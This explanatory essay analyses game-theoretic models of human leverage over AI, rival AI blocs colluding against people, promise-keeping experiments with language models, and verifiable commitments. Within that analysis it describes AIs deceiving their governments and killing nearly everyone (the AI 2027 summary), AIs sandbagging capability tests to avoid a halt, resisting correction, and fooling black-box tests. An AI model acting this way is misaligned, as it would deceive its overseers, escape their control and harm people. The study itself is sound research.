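Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, of which humans get x and the AI gets 1 − x. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its normal productivity it would keep without human help. It ranges from 0, where the AI can do nothing alone, to 1, where it doesn't need people. The parameter γ is the damage humans could do to the AI if the two sides failed to agree, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help.

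Suppose first that the AI gives no weight to human welfare. If it cooperates, it produces 1 − x of its maximum. If it breaks with humans, it has all the resources but produces only θ, and loses γ in the conflict. It therefore cooperates only if 1 − x > θ − γ, or x < 1 − θ + γ.

The share that leaves humans as well off as before AI is x_h. Such an AI will leave them that much only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

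This is the earlier condition for a credible promise, with the AI as the senior partner and 1 − θ + γ in place of w + k.

Humans may need far fewer resources to live as well as they did before AI, because AI can make those resources more productive. Mohseni sets human welfare at 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is the productivity of those resources. Before AI, x and s were both 1, so human welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. Humans reach the same level whenever sx equals 1, so the share they need, x_h, is 1/s. If AI makes their resources five times as productive, they need a fifth of what they had.

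The table applies the condition to that case. It assumes that a fifth is also enough to keep human workers and institutions going.

| Independence (θ) | Cost humans can impose (γ) | Limit on what the AI will leave them | Enough for x_h = 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | No, because the limit has to exceed 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
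| 0.90 | 0.075 | 0.175 | No |

When γ is 0, trade can protect humans only while θ is below 0.8. The last two rows differ because the AI's capability has doubled while the absolute amount of damage humans can do has stayed the same. Mohseni assumes that γ will shrink this way and that θ will rise. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither follows from the model. If AI kept creating new tasks that only people could do, θ might never get close to 1.

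Even when the condition holds, humans may get much less than the limit. Suppose they would lose half of their pre-AI welfare in a breakdown. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could then offer them a share of 0.08, and they would accept because a breakdown would leave them no better off. This can happen even when θ is 0, as long as 0.08 is enough to keep them working.

### When only care is left

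Once θ reaches 1 and γ is 0, an AI that gives no weight to human welfare loses something on every unit it leaves to people. People then depend on an AI's alignment, α, the weight it gives their welfare relative to its own goal.

Let κ be the AI's capability, measured as the output it gets from one unit of resources. Leaving humans x_h costs it κx_h and brings them 0.632 of welfare. The AI gains from this only if α × 0.632 is greater than (1 − α) × κx_h, so the required alignment is at least

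κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632)

With x_h at 0.20, the minimum requirement is about 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the requirement rises to 0.84 and 0.98.

The trend matters more than the exact numbers, which mean little because they depend on the units used for the AI's goal and human welfare. If more resources are always worth more to a more capable AI, the required alignment approaches 1. Mohseni calls this condition the premise of insatiable goals, and near-perfect alignment is necessary only if it is true. An AI that wanted a fixed amount of something could leave the rest to people and lose little.

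### What rivals add

Rivalry between AIs can get humans considerably better terms while AI still needs people. Mohseni considers several AIs bidding to partner with humans, who can work with only one of them. The bids rise until the human share reaches 1 − θ, at which point the winner would do just as well by losing.

| Independence (θ) | Share from one AI with nearly all the bargaining power | Share from rival AIs |
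|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

In the first row, rivalry makes people far better off than they were before AI, and its end leaves them with only about half of their pre-AI welfare. In the last row, they have little to lose because even rival bidders offer less than the 0.20 they need. Rivalry also helps people only if the rivals bid separately, and Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or systems that one developer runs, may bargain as a single party.

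Competition among humans has the opposite effect. If an AI can get the same help from several groups, the groups undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement, however much the AI needs the help. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the most advanced chip factories, could keep its leverage long after everyone else had lost theirs. Average human welfare could then look healthy even though most people were worse off than before AI.

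The limit of 1 − θ assumes that an AI without human partners can still produce alone, so it does not cover a war between blocs. Suppose that two blocs with a θ of 1 are fighting over a prize worth 1, and that whichever has human help wins 60 percent of the time. Each would offer up to 0.20 in advance to have that help rather than let its rival have it. The help becomes worthless once the war is won. Rivalry can therefore give people leverage even over AI that does not need them for production, but this leverage is as short-lived as that of the weakest partners in the five-player game.

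Rivalry may also weaken whatever care AI systems have for people. Suppose some systems leave people 20 percent of their resources, others leave nothing, and systems spread in proportion to what they keep. Mohseni shows that the systems that leave nothing will take over unless they face an expected penalty of at least 20 percent. If monitors catch half of them and take away 30 percent of what they hold, the expected penalty is only 15 percent. War could make the problem worse, because a bloc that spends a fifth of its resources on people has less left to fight with.

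### A lone winner that still wants human output

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) is more hopeful about what happens without rivals. Thompson imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that gives no weight to human welfare and wants the zinc that people own. Thompson then removes people's protections from this scenario one by one.

| Situation | What restrains the superintelligence | Result if the restraint works |
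|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish theft | The punishment | It buys the zinc |
| It is too strong to punish but has rivals | People can move to a rival's territory | It takes some of the zinc and leaves the rest |
| It has no rivals | People with nothing left would produce less | It taxes them |
| It has only one chance to take anything | People can refuse to produce a surplus | It pays in advance |

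The calculation is the same with and without rivals. The superintelligence can steal everything now and get S, but then gets only s in every later period. Or it can take a moderate amount, T, every time. It chooses moderation when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is how much it values the next period compared with the present one. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, it holds back when δ is at least 0.5. Rivals make s small because people leave, while under a lone superintelligence s is small because people have no reason to work hard.

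Thompson concludes that people do worse without rivals but probably avoid catastrophe. How much worse is unclear, because the model assigns moderate taking the same payoffs with or without rivals. We would expect a ruler to tax subjects more heavily if they cannot leave. In the earlier table of fates, this would count as a partnership kept on worse terms, and Thompson accepts that it could amount to slavery.

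Rivalry could make theft more likely in this model. Suppose δ is 0.9 in peacetime, but war gives a bloc only a 50 percent chance of surviving into the next period. Its effective δ falls to 0.45, which is below the threshold, so it takes everything now. People might be safer under a secure winner than under a desperate contender, as long as the winner still wants what they make.

Thompson's argument is weakest on that condition. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But a patient superintelligence also has more reason to build its own zinc mines, which cost a lot at first and then make human miners unnecessary. In Mohseni's terms, Thompson is describing a θ below 1.

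Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that wants nothing people own. It would have little reason to steal from people, though it might harm them through side effects such as pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, but it's hard to see what they could pay with.

### Comparative advantage and the price of keeping people

Some economists expect human work to stay valuable even if AI is better at everything. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that you gain by leaving a task to someone else when your time is worth more elsewhere. Suppose a person makes one part an hour. An AI system could make ten but earns more from design work, so it gains by leaving the parts to people. Thompson uses this argument to explain why a superintelligence would want zinc from humans at all.

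But people also use land and energy. If the resources that support a person for an hour could run machines that make three parts, the AI would gain more by taking those resources. The economics writer Noah Smith, who defends the comparative-advantage argument, acknowledges this exception. Mohseni replies that comparative advantage only keeps θ below 1, whereas people need 1 − θ to be greater than x_h. If people add 5 percent to the AI's output and need 20 percent of the resources, the AI is better off without them.

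Economic growth could greatly reduce the share of resources needed to support people. If s rose to 100, they would need only 1 percent. An AI that gave their welfare no weight would still have no reason to leave them that share, but one that cared about them somewhat would find it easier to be generous. If κ rises from 10 to 100 while s stays at 5, the minimum alignment climbs from 0.76 to 0.97. If s also rises tenfold, to 50, the minimum stays at 0.76, and if s grew faster than κ, the minimum would fall.

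So the disagreement is partly about whether human needs shrink as fast as AI finds new uses for resources. Mohseni doubts that they do, because people need some land, food and energy whatever the technology, and an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount of resources. The worry is reasonable, but nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will have open-ended goals.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed relying on law instead, so that people could live on income from what they own. This would make ownership the most durable contribution in the first table. Mohseni replies that a law can protect people without leverage only if something enforces it. The enforcer would have to be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment.

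### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett argued in a 2024 essay, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. Their partnership with the AI would end, but they would be no worse off than before AI.

Lepidus's fate gives this argument some support, since Octavian let him live once he was harmless. But Octavian had already taken his army and provinces. Similarly, an AI with no wish to hurt anybody could still outbid people for land, energy and materials until they could no longer afford enough.

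The end of a rivalry would also remove one motive for violence. While blocs are fighting, each has a reason to attack the people who repair power stations or guard data centres for its rival. After victory, the winner would have no military reason to attack those people unless it expected them to rebel.

Mohseni's other reply is that people may want not only food and comfort but also the ability to correct the AI, and an AI that values its own goal has a reason to resist correction. Suppose that people care equally about consumption and control, that full control would give them a 50 percent chance of correcting the AI, and that the AI has fully achieved a limited goal. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will accept their control only if its alignment is at least 0.5. This threshold does not rise with capability, but it rises to 0.67 if full control would make correction certain,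 because the AI then gives up more by accepting control.

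## Whether rival AI blocs would settle with each other at human expense

Competing AI blocs might offer people good terms, but only while each would lose something if people helped its rival. If the blocs can settle their differences directly, neither has to keep offering those terms. In 311 BC, Seleucus's allies made peace with Antigonus and left Seleucus to fight him alone. Whether AI blocs would do the same to humans depends largely on whether AI systems would find it easier to trust each other than to trust people.

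### Bargains that leave humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think a single AI may dominate the others, leaving it nobody to settle with. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they consider the case where several AIs coexist and need rules about property. Two AIs could agree to leave each other's possessions alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. A man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn does not get a reputation as a thief, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to view taking human property in much the same way.

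Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. Nobody could predict when the human residents would take over, but few people would expect the arrangement to last. The two writers think human ownership of most of the world would be just as unstable once AIs were far more capable than people.

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis explains how rivals could reach such a bargain without any loyalty to each other. In the essay's example, a member of a pre-industrial tribe makes a sensible offer to one of two hostile industrial nations: to guide it to local resources in return for protection. But before the next meeting with the tribe, the two nations talk to each other many times about other business. One hints at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in those talks, the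 other makes a better offer, and they divide the land. The tribe loses because the powerful can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, points to the history of colonialism. European empires fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of the world between them, often cutting out their native allies. An indigenous leader who expected the laws Europeans observed among themselves to protect his people too would have been disastrously wrong. In the 1783 peace with the United States, for example, Britain gave up its claim to the land south of the Great Lakes, where several native nations had fought on its side. The treaty did not mention those nations.

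Some settlements between empires spared the people living between them. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave central Siam independent, because each preferred a weak neighbour to a border with the other. Siam survived, though it lost outlying territory to both. Humans seem unlikely to be useful as a buffer between AI blocs, because the blocs might run on computers scattered across the same countries.

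### The deal in "AI 2027"

The best-known story of such a settlement is the less hopeful of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in April 2025. They chose 2027 because they then considered it the single most likely year for AI with general human abilities to arrive, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

In the "race" ending, an American AI called Agent-5 and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, both have goals that their makers did not intend. In 2028 they agree to support each other's interests against humans. Each then convinces its own country's leaders that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both countries give AI control of their arms industries. In 2029 the two governments make peace and replace both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, although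 the governments believe it will serve both nations. For a while people live in luxury on a basic income, although hardly anyone's work is still needed. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone because people are in the way of its expansion.

In this story the rivalry does people more harm than good, because each government, fearing the other side, hands over the weapons and factories that gave it leverage.

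Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that two AIs could carry out this deal. The weaker one would have no good way to check whether the stronger was cheating in the design of their successor. Combining their goals might take years, even if someone discovered how, and meanwhile people could become suspicious or a third system could overtake both.

Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery to a fight. Suppose a fight had a 50 percent chance of destroying both, while Agent-5 would win 40 percent of the time and its rival 10 percent. They could instead draw lots, with an 80 percent chance for Agent-5 and 20 percent for its rival, and delete the loser. This would double each side's chance of survival, but they would still need someone to enforce the deletion. If they could not agree and fought, people would not necessarily be safer, because they would have to survive the war.

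In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, two misaligned AIs bargain with a third that is aligned with the United States. The misaligned AIs would probably lose a war, but they could kill a great many people first. The third AI wants to prevent this, so it concedes more than their strength alone would justify. They get three-quarters of outer space and leave Earth alone, and the United States and its allies get the remaining quarter.

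The American AI reports the whole negotiation to the White House. China's AI tells the country's leaders only about an arms control treaty, and they eventually lose power. People in both countries have an AI that takes part in the settlement, but only one of the AIs cares about the people it represents. Kokotajlo commented that the events felt a bit too fast and too optimistic.

### Why AIs might not form one camp

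Jacob Cannell replied to Ruthenis that AIs with different goals have no particular reason to unite against humans. He thought some of them would probably be partly aligned, and that the human interests they shared would make them natural allies of each other and of people. The misaligned AIs might then form a coalition of necessity against this alliance. Cannell compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and thought the Axis powers would have fought each other if they had won.

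This is a reasonable guess about who would side with whom, but it is less reassuring for people the friendlier coalition cares about only a little. Churchill and Roosevelt were on the better side in the Second World War, but they still gave way to Stalin over Poland to keep their coalition together.

Cannell also disputed the colonial comparison. The colonisers competed fiercely, and native peoples who chose their allies well could do better than others. Cannell's example was the Cherokee, who fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. But in the 1830s, when the Cherokee no longer had a rival power to turn to, the United States expelled most of them from their land.

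Another argument is that taking one group's property makes everyone else wonder who will be next. Societies let people over 80 keep their savings, partly because younger people would feel less secure if those savings were taken. An AI system can expect newer systems to overtake it, so it may want rules that protect whoever has fallen behind. Hanson proposes relying on law for a similar reason. He argues that AIs will need law to keep the peace among themselves and that people will be safer if they live under the same law.

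In the coalition games, this fear kept the peace among players with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. It did not protect the weakest player when the strengths were 2, 4, 7 and 10, because the 4 and the 7 did not need the 2's help against the 10. The games suggest that humans would be similarly exposed if taking their property left the balance between the AI blocs unchanged. Older AI systems might still object, unless they expected their successors to pursue the same goals.

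AIs that broke the law together would also have trouble enforcing their bargain, since they could not take each other to court. Any one of them could warn humans about the others in return for a reward. People may be unwilling to promise an AI a large share of future resources, but a small share might be enough for an AI with modest goals.

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, to give them a reason to stay within the law. Without such rights, humans and AIs may each do best to attack first. The rights could let the two sides make many small trades, and both would then expect to lose future gains from trade if they went to war. Like Thompson's argument, the proposal works only while AIs still want what people make.

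### Cortés as a model for an AI bloc

The economist James Miller compares AI factions to Hernán Cortés, who could easily have lost his war against the Aztecs. Spain was growing stronger in the Americas, so waiting might have been safer, but Cortés wanted to conquer the Aztecs before another Spaniard did. Miller thinks an AI faction might also strike early to get ahead of its rivals, while it still needs human allies to win.

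Miller adds that the Spanish gave their native allies substantial long-term benefits, and that AIs might keep promises to humans to gain a reputation for treating friends well. The same concern for reputation could lead AIs to punish opponents terribly. Miller also expects more cruelty from a faction that is unsure of winning, because it has a greater need to frighten people into submission.

The comparison depends on several assumptions that Miller acknowledges, including that alignment fails and that no AI pulls far ahead of the others. The reputation argument also assumes that the winner still needs others' cooperation. Tlaxcala kept its main privileges under a Crown that still wanted soldiers and settlers, but an AI bloc that had beaten all its rivals might never need another ally.

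Cortés's dealings with other Spaniards give some support to the opposite view. In May 1520 he defeated a larger Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him, then recruited most of its men for the war against the Aztecs. Two groups that had just fought each other were soon cooperating at a third party's expense. But Cortés still needed many thousands of native allies to win and could not have replaced them with Spaniards.

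### How well language models keep promises

There is some experimental evidence on how AI systems treat their allies, all of it from games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play a board game in which seven European powers negotiate, then simultaneously issue orders to their armies and fleets. Players are free to break their promises. To measure reliability, the researchers tracked four models that each played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified France's promises, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them.

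| What France promised | Share of promises broken, from the most to the least reliable model |
|---|---|
| To join an attack | 60 to 78% |
| To support another player's units | 66 to 76% |
| To respect a non-aggression pact | 19 to 49% |
| To stay neutral | 10 to 30% |

Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a breach, and models like these often wrote support orders that the game rejected. The judging was also imperfect, since the judges agreed on only 84 percent of a sample of messages.

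The models kept promises to leave somebody alone much more reliably than promises to help. If AI blocs behaved similarly, they would find it easier to stop fighting each other than to organise a joint attack on humans. That would give humans some protection against violence, but a truce alone could end the blocs' competition for human help.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in a new game similar to *Risk*. Four players, each with a secret objective, fight over 12 territories and can make private, non-binding deals. Forty people from the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each with one human and three AI players. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with a model in the human's place.

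The models kept 70.2 percent of their agreements and the humans kept 65.4 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The claim in the paper's abstract that humans were significantly less reliable was true only in comparison with one of the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7 percent.

O'Neill and colleagues also found that instructions could change how the models behaved. When they told a model to deal with only one opponent, it kept 77.0 percent of its agreements, up from 70.6 percent. When they told it to deceive others where necessary, it kept only 62.2 percent, but its win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 percent.

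Both games allow only one winner, so they reward a well-timed betrayal more than most real partnerships would. Newer models have also replaced the ones in these experiments. More importantly, the human and the model that took the human's place both faced three AI opponents, so the comparison can't show whether models keep their word to each other more often than to people. An experiment could test this by offering a model the same deal with a human and with another AI, and telling it which partner was which.

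### Trust between the blocs and the value of human help

The blocs' choice depends on how much damage people can do by resisting. In an example with invented numbers, two equally strong AI blocs and humans together hold resources worth 1, of which humans hold 0.20. If the blocs make peace and leave people alone, each has 0.40. If they make peace and take the human share, each has 0.50 minus half the damage from resistance. The blocs therefore gain by taking the human share only if the total damage is less than 0.20.

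One bloc could instead fight the other with human help and let people keep a fifth of what survives. If the war destroys 0.30, the bloc gets 0.56 if it wins and nothing if it loses. The table compares this with a settlement at human expense, assuming that people cannot resist the settlement and that a bloc gets nothing if its rival betrays it.

| Chance of winning with human help | Value of fighting | How reliable the rival must be for the settlement to be better |
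|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.39 | More than 78% |
| 80% | 0.45 | More than 90% |
| 90% | 0.50 | Even a perfectly reliable rival is slightly worse |

A bloc that planned to cheat its human allies after winning would expect to keep the whole 0.70. With a 70 percent chance of winning, fighting would then be worth 0.49 to it instead of 0.39. The bloc least likely to honour its offers might therefore make people the most generous ones.

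Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to be very reliable partners for each other, because they may be able to inspect each other's minds. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives reasons to doubt that AIs and humans could strike a lasting bargain, and some of these would also apply to two AI blocs. AI capabilities are hard to measure and can improve suddenly, so a bloc might overestimate its chances in a war, or make an agreement and soon become strong enough to want better terms.

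Goldstein also argues that enemies find it easier to limit a war when they have similar things to protect. Humans have cities and civilians, and AIs may have neither. Two AI blocs would both have data centres, so they could agree to spare those more easily than either could agree on limits with people.

The bargaining theory Goldstein uses applies only to AIs with roughly human-level power. Far stronger systems would have little more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. Humans would therefore probably do better if the blocs negotiated early, while people still controlled power stations, chip factories and armies. But people would also need to know that the blocs were negotiating. In *AI 2027*, both governments still have considerable power when the two AIs reach their agreement, but they think the AIs are each other's enemies, so they don't use that power against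 them.

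## Whether verifiable commitments could bind victorious AI systems

A verifiable commitment is a promise that the other party can confirm is binding before relying on it. Human allies face a commitment problem partly because nobody can look inside a government and see what it will do after a victory. An AI system is a program, which others can in principle read before they rely on it. Each side could then make its own behaviour depend on what the other's program will do.

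### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004. In his version of a game, players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

The usual example is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players meet once and each decides whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's payoffs in the version from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

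| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting brings 1 more whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect and get 0, although they could have had 2 each.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution, in which both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Each player then gets 2. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

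Checking for exact copies is fragile. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that if somebody adds a comment to one copy, the other will defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Later designs check behaviour instead. The program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that both will find the proof and cooperate, even though the reasoning looks circular.

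*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does in the simulation. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which leads to simulations within simulations. The 5 percent chance ends this chain after 19 simulations on average, and both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gets an average payoff of only 0.15 against it.

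All these results assume that neither player can change its program after the other has read it. A one-shot game leaves no time for such a change, but an AI bloc that received human help during a conflict and was due to give something in return after victory would have plenty. Reading the bloc's program would protect people only if something also stopped the bloc from replacing it.

### Two tests and their limits

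Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play such games. They first had models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for 10 rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict.

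Another model, Kimi-K2, then wrote programs that played each other in 10 runs of 10 stages. Between stages, each player could read its opponent's last program and revise its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some players simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. They then used the payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the non-deceptive or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers always won.

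The programs did most of their code-reading in the first stage and later relied more on how the opponent had played before, so some of the cooperation probably came from repetition. Repetition would not restrain a bloc that has already won and no longer needs people, because it faces no later round.

Duclaux and colleagues studied the one-shot game using eight small programs. They varied transparency, which is 0 if a program has no information about which opponent it faces and 1 if it has complete information. They also varied caution, which is the minimum probability of facing a suitable partner at which a program will cooperate.

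With caution at 0.8 and information about the opponent's behaviour, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These sharp thresholds depend on an assumption about two pairings that nobody can yet settle mathematically. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but not at a single threshold.

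Duclaux and colleagues also proved that transparency achieves nothing if both players can cheat undetected. If each can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which here means that both defect. Their example is black-box testing, in which the tester sees only how a system responds to chosen inputs. An AI that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards.

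Large neural networks are much harder to read than these programs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. A network that took another's weights as input would have to grow to handle them, and the other would then have to grow to read it. Networks that behave alike can also have very different weights. Even for ordinary code, no general method can decide what every program will do.

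Lin and colleagues have language models write short programs that other models can read, which avoids the need to read the models' weights. The programs quickly reached the best outcome in three simple games, but they performed unstably in a food-gathering game, and some of the code didn't run. The players in all these games had shared interests, so none had a reason to break a promise.

An AI bloc could similarly leave one decision to a short program, such as one that releases payments to people after a victory. People could read that program, but they would still have to worry about the large network that could switch it off.

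### How a powerful state might reassure weaker ones

The nearest worked-out proposal concerns states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) imagine that the United States is about to obtain AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival. The rivals might attack first unless they believe the United States will hold back.

Patell and Guest show why expensive gestures would not be very convincing. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government, which spends 30 on signs of goodwill. The 30 is gone whatever it does next, so it still gains 100 by dominating. It may even be more willing than a peaceful government to spend the 30, because it gains more from preventing an early attack. A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its word is more useful, but it has to be at least 100.

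| Mechanism | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and public promises | Breaking a promise damages the state's reputation | A dominant state may no longer care |
| Rules in model specifications, the documents that say how a developer wants its AI to behave | AI systems refuse to help threaten other countries | Training doesn't reliably make them obey |
| Limits in hardware | Chips keep AI systems from having certain capabilities | The technology may take several years to develop |
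| Changes to institutions | Restrained officials, rules on using AI, more oversight of secret weapons and stronger war powers for Congress make an attack harder | Officials and their aims change |
| Escrow | A third party holds assets and keeps them if the state breaks its promise | The state may take them back by force |
| Active shields | Weapons work only in response to an attack | Either side may deceive the weapons |
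| Automatic degradation | A first strike triggers the locking or destruction of the attacker's own key assets | False alarms could be disastrous, and the state could build new systems without the trigger |

The last three are speculative, although automatic punishment has a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party reported serious violations, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

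Patell and Guest name three open technical problems: making AI systems follow their specifications reliably, verifying claims about AI systems, and making systems hard to deceive. They think the United States would find it difficult to make a credible promise if rivals were certain that it would gain overwhelming power and want to use it. It would be easier if rivals doubted either of these things, or if they expected to catch up and so needed reassurance only for a while. Humans could not count on catching up with a victorious AI bloc, so a promise to them would have to last much longer.

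### What a promise to humans would need

Language models already make promises to each other, and they break many of them. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) followed 525 promises by AI agents to send money or goods in simulated trading. The agents kept about 34 percent of them in time. They kept 57 percent of the promises in emails labelled misaligned but only 32 percent of those in neutral emails, so a neutral email was not a sign that the agent would keep its promise. Agents can also break promises without bad faith, because they promise things they cannot deliver. *Empty Commitments* (2026) measures how often AI agents do this with users.

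**Humans must be able to check the promise.** They would need to know that the AI systems they had examined would behave as promised, and that no others were hidden in secret data centres. At the end of 2026, people can test models and read their specifications. Computers can also check proofs about small programs. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code behind the proofs by Duclaux and colleagues, and a small checking program verified every theorem, so nobody had to trust the agents. There is no comparable proof that a large neural network will keep a promise. In February, Patell and Guest described the technology for verifying such claims as "relatively nascent".

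**A commitment must bind an AI system's copies and successors.** Comparing two weight files shows whether they are identical. But Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo a model's trained refusals, so people would need to know that nobody had altered the system since they checked it.

Successors are harder to bind, because AI systems help to build them. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to make the guarantee persist over many generations. Persistence could also be dangerous, because a mistake in the original guarantee would be very hard to correct.

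**The commitment must still bind the AI after it grows more powerful.** Suppose a bloc puts a tenth of its resources in escrow and the rest then grow a hundredfold. The escrow is now only about 0.1 percent of what the bloc owns, so losing it would hardly matter. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts, but an AI bloc might not care about those. Escrow is common in business, but no existing arrangement could hold enough to restrain a bloc that had defeated all its rivals.

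**Something must enforce the commitment.** Courts can enforce contracts with AI companies because governments are stronger than the companies, but they could not enforce one against a bloc stronger than every government. That leaves Mohseni's two candidates, another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose constraining an AI with an objective that rewards it for increasing people's power to achieve their goals, especially that of people with the least power. They argue that an AI with this objective would have reason to make commitments to people. But people would still have to check that the AI had this objective.

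### Making the promise while humans can still stop

The timing of a promise may matter as much as its design. Mohseni considers two periods. After the first, humans can stop the development of more capable and independent AI, which preserves the existing division of resources. If they let development continue, they have to accept whatever the stronger AI agrees to in the second period. The numbers in the table are invented.

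| | Humans get | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Humans halt development | 40 | 60 |
| Development continues without a credible promise | 10 | 990 |
| Development continues with a credible promise of 100 | 100 | 900 |

Without a credible promise, humans halt because halting gives them 40 and continuing would give them only 10. Both sides would be better off if the AI could make a binding promise to give humans 100. Mohseni shows that if the AI can commit itself in the first period, humans never halt when continuing could benefit both sides. An AI that cared enough about people could also avoid the halt without a binding commitment.

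In this example, any promise between 40 and 940 is better for both sides than halting. The amount promised depends on their bargaining power, and a weak human side might get little more than 40. But once humans can no longer halt development, an AI that cares only about its own share has no reason to offer more than 10. Mohseni therefore recommends building commitment devices while humans still have leverage, and warns that the AI may later be able to outthink whatever enforces them.

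Humans also have to know when to use the threat. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. A capable AI that wants development to continue then has a reason to do badly on tests, even if it is aligned. If continuing is worth 100 to it and testers would catch it 60 percent of the time, it gains by hiding its ability as long as the loss from hiding is less than 40. Mohseni finds that if highly capable systems are also fairly rare, all of them hide and testers learn nothing from the results. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

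Rivalry between AI blocs could help people get a verifiable commitment. In the earlier example of two blocs at war, a bloc that planned to cheat could make people the most generous offer because it would not plan to keep it. If people could check offers, they would ignore that one, and an honest bloc would have a reason to make itself easy to inspect. That reason would disappear once the bloc no longer needed human help, so the checks would have to be in place before the rivalry ended.

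### If AI systems can verify only each other

Better verification could also make people's position worse. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if two AIs found it hard to inspect each other's minds, they might redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Humans could not take part in such deals, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

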